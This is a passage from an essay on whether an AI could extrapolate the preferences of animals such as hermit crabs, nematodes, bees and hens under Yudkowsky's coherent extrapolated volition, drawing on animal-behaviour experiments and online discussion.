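Suppose an AI is watching a hermit crab that lives in a periwinkle shell that fits it well. The shell is wedged between two stones on a beach, and a tractor is about to drive over it. A less attractive but usable top shell lies just outside the tractor's path. The crab has no way of knowing about the tractor.

If the AI can stop the tractor, it should, and it won't need to extrapolate anything. Yudkowsky's list of ways to help Fred similarly includes quietly moving the diamond from box B to box A. But suppose the AI can only leave the crab alone or drive it out with a mild shock. The crab's own choice is to stay, since crabs may stay for more than an hour in a shell that an experimenter has clamped in place. Whether driving the crab out would help it depends on what it would choose if it knew about the tractor, and there are several ways to add that knowledge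 to a model of a crab.

The AI could add the fact that something heavy will break the model crab's shell in a minute. To understand this, the model crab would need an idea of future events beyond anything it can sense. There is no evidence that crabs have one, so the AI would have to build it in.

An AI could also add a sign of danger that crabs already respond to, such as the smell of a predator. But in Magee and Elwood's experiment, that smell made shocked crabs more likely to stay in their shells, so a crab warned this way would probably stay in the shell that is about to kill it. The warning would also be false, since there is no predator.

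The most promising method uses the AI's forecast and takes only the ranking of outcomes from the crab. The AI forecasts that in a minute the periwinkle shell will be in pieces and the top shell will be whole. Hermit crabs prefer periwinkle shells to top shells, but they most need a shell that protects them, so it is a safe guess that a crab would take an intact top shell over a broken periwinkle shell. Nobody seems to have tested this. The AI can then do Fred's calculation with its own forecast in place of the crab's expectations, leaving the crab's values unchanged, and conclude that the crab would rather move.

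Extrapolation shows that the crab would want a different shell, but not that it would want to live. Crabs do many things that keep them alive, but no experiment has given a crab a choice whose outcome it could recognise as its own death. The AI still has a good reason to save the crab, because being crushed is bad for it and may hurt. That reason is based on the crab's welfare, so it would be just as strong if extrapolation gave no result.

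The crab may well resist the AI too, and scramble back under the tractor, since most of the crabs that left their shells after shocks in the Belfast experiments went back to them. Yudkowsky thinks that a person helping a friend shouldn't extrapolate beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives. He measures the distance of an extrapolation by how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The distance is short if Fred would accept the wish as soon as he heard the facts, and long if he would find it incomprehensible. Nobody can explain anything to a crab, so this safeguard is missing however obvious the extrapolation seems.

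### Undefined, trivial or somebody else's will

The nematode has the least for the clauses to work on, and people who have thought about extrapolating it have given three incompatible answers.

One view is that an animal's extrapolated volition is undefined. According to a comment on LessWrong, dogs and nematodes have no wish about how anyone should extrapolate them, and asking for their coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is like asking for "the GDP per capita of the Klein four-group". The Klein four-group is a mathematical structure with four elements. It has no people or economy, so its GDP per capita is undefined rather than zero.

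Yudkowsky's clauses apply together, so a creature that can't supply what one of them needs doesn't seem to have a CEV in his sense. But the same reasoning would rule out human infants, who also have no wishes about extrapolation, and Yudkowsky wants CEV to include them. He worries that an infant extrapolated on its own might lack the complexity to want what adults would call rescue, which assumes that the extrapolation would give an answer, even if a bad one. And when a rat is about to press a lever for food that would disgust it, there is a fact about what it would do if it knew, even if it has no views about its own desires. So the other clauses can still be useful when one doesn't apply. The comparison with the Klein four-group is too strong for dogs but close to right for worms, which have no expectations that we know of for an AI to correct.

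One reply to that comment is that a worm's goals are easy to extrapolate. On this view, people want to extrapolate human values because those values grow and change, but a worm's goals hardly change, so extrapolation would return the goals it already has. Some people have suggested using the worm to test alignment methods, since a method that can't turn a worm's complete wiring diagram into a world of well-fed worms probably can't be trusted with humans.

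Katzen and colleagues' experiment counts against this answer. Worms that had already lived with both kinds of bacteria favoured the better kind more strongly, so if knowing more means having tried both foods, extrapolation changes the worm's preferences. The answer also assumes that we already know the worm's goals. If the goal is to reach diacetyl, extrapolation leads to a worm starving on a scented plate, but if the goal is to eat, it leads to a worm with bacteria. The worm's behaviour alone fits either goal, so the view that the goal is to eat, however obvious it seems, is a human interpretation of what the crawling is for.

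Watching an animal only in the surroundings it evolved in, where its behaviour works as it should, shows what the behaviour is good for, but not necessarily what the animal wants. A moth's tilt, for example, keeps it level under an open sky and goes wrong only near a lamp. Applied strictly, this method might identify a worm's goal as making more copies of its genes, which worms do not want.

Moret accepts that many animals can't reflect on their values, but replies that humans can't work out their own extrapolated volitions either. In both cases, the AI would enhance its model of the human or animal until the model could work them out. He says we have no idea what an extrapolated squirrel would want and that it might be something weird, but he doesn't consider this a reason to leave squirrels out.

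That raises the question of whether the enhanced model's will still belongs to the animal. Moret addresses a related question, arguing that a radically enhanced animal could be the same individual if the change is gradual, adds new abilities without removing old ones, and preserves the animal's memories and many of its basic desires. He also stresses that the AI would alter only models, so no real squirrel would cease to exist.

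Even if all those points are correct, they may not answer the question, because an individual can survive a change that gives it entirely new wants. A baby and the lawyer she becomes are the same person, but it would be odd to say that the baby wanted to practise law. Yudkowsky similarly observes that the idea that a six-month-old is destined to become an adult human exists in its genes and its parents, not in its own mind. An AI could at least follow an infant's normal course of development, whereas a hermit crab normally develops into a larger hermit crab.

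Yudkowsky also imagines a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads his wishes from its waving leaves. The result would have nothing to do with Fred, even if someone called it his extrapolated volition. A real extrapolation should depend on the mind it starts from. An AI could test this by giving the same enhancement to models of a crab, a bee and a worm. If all three came out wanting libraries, friendship and long lives, those wants would have come from the enhancement.

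Even if the three came out different, the choice of enhancement would be a further problem. One enhancement might give a crab the ability to plan, and the enhanced crab might want a lifetime's supply of shells in graded sizes. Another might give it attachments to other crabs, and it might then want to give its best shells away. Both keep the crab's interest in shells, and nothing in the crab favours one enhancement over the other, so the designer has to choose. The best reply to Moret's point that humans need enhancing too is that a human's wishes about what kind of person to be would at least narrow the options.

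Animals couldn't correct the designer afterwards either. One contributor to these discussions imagined a paradise for dogs where designers had ended rivalry over rank, made the dogs immortal and taught them to enjoy art. The contributor admitted that this was a human paradise lazily applied to dogs. The dogs probably wouldn't complain, but their enjoyment of art would show only that the enhancement had worked, not that the original dogs would have chosen it.

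### Only what the animal could learn for itself

A middle position would avoid most of these problems. It is an inference from the experiments already described, and nobody seems to have defended it for animals. The AI would extrapolate an animal's preferences only through changes that the animal's own learning could produce. It could predict what the animal would choose after experiencing the options as they really are, without putting the animal through the experience. But it couldn't give the animal it models any new way of learning, or any idea that animals of its kind can't acquire.

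There is a precedent for humans in a comment on Arbital, where a reader suggests limiting someone's better self to knowledge and skills the person could have gained with enough time and resources. The reader is responding to the objection that a perfected self might find the original's life hopeless by comparison and recommend death. The limited self would instead see the original as misinformed but able to improve. For animals, the same limit would also keep the designer from deciding what the animal would prefer.

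It also makes up for the missing safeguard. Fred can agree or disagree when someone explains where the diamond is. An animal can't, but often it can try the thing and choose again, which lets an AI check its prediction:

| Animal | What it does now | Experience that would inform it | What it would probably do then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat that is no longer thirsty | Works hard for a drink | A sip in its present state | Work less |
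| Bumblebee | Flies to the colour that used to mean strong sugar | Several visits that yield only water | Try other colours |
| Hermit crab | Stays in a shell that will soon shock it | The shocks | Move more readily into a new shell |
| Nematode | Divides its feeding between two bacteria | A day with both | Favour the better one more |

On this position, not everything that learns has a volition. A rat's severed spinal cord can learn to keep a leg raised, but extrapolating from that learning would predict only that the leg stays up for longer. An AI can use learning to work out how a preference would develop only if the learner has a preference to begin with, which is doubtful for the cord and uncertain for the worm.

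Some learning should also not count. Researchers have reversed worms' food preferences by pairing the less preferred food with cocaine, and the worms did that learning themselves. The requirement that the animal experience the options as they really are excludes this case, because the cocaine wasn't part of the food. The requirement also helps with moods. A shaken bee may refuse a flower that is full of nectar, but if the AI models her trying it a few times, the modeled bee will probably come to expect better of it. Hunger is harder, because the same wound really does feel different to a starving mouse and a well-fed one. The AI would have to treat the mouse's preferences when starving and when well fed as separate, and people would have to decide which should guide a decision that affects the mouse in both conditions.

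Sometimes the outcome would depend on which option the animal tried first. Yudkowsky calls unpredictability in an extrapolated volition "spread", and wants the AI to leave choices open when spread is high. That seems sensible for animals too. If a model of a goldfish ended up preferring whichever tank it had lived in first, the AI should conclude that the goldfish has no settled preference between the tanks and, if it can, let the fish move freely between them.

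Hens that keep returning to trap-nests are a harder case, because they have already experienced being trapped. The middle position implies that such a hen prefers a nest with a trap to no nest. She may want a nest enough to put up with being trapped, or she may never have connected going in with not getting out. An experimenter could test this by varying how long the nest holds her. If she uses it just as often when it holds her for five hours as when it holds her for ten minutes, she probably isn't taking the confinement into account, and the AI shouldn't conclude that she accepts it.

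The position helps least with preferences about death, where the stakes are highest. A crab could learn to distrust a shell that has started to crack around it, and Elwood's results suggest that it would then take a new shell more readily, but it can't learn from being crushed to death. An AI could give its model crab a smaller accident, but the resulting preference would be about cracking shells, not about dying. Similarly, a rat could spend a month in a safe cage and a month in a field and then choose between them. That comparison would be much longer than those in the rat experiments described earlier, but it still wouldn't show whether the rat would trade years of life for the field.

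The limit would also weaken Moret's reply about the ants. He hoped that extrapolated ants would want something different from what ants want now, perhaps superhuman intelligence, which might be easier to reconcile with human wishes. But no ant could come to want that through its own learning. Under the limit, 20 quadrillion extrapolated ants would want roughly what they want now, though they would be better informed about things like where to find food. Moret would have to rely on his other reply, the weights, and nobody has the figures it needs for the strength of an ant's interests.
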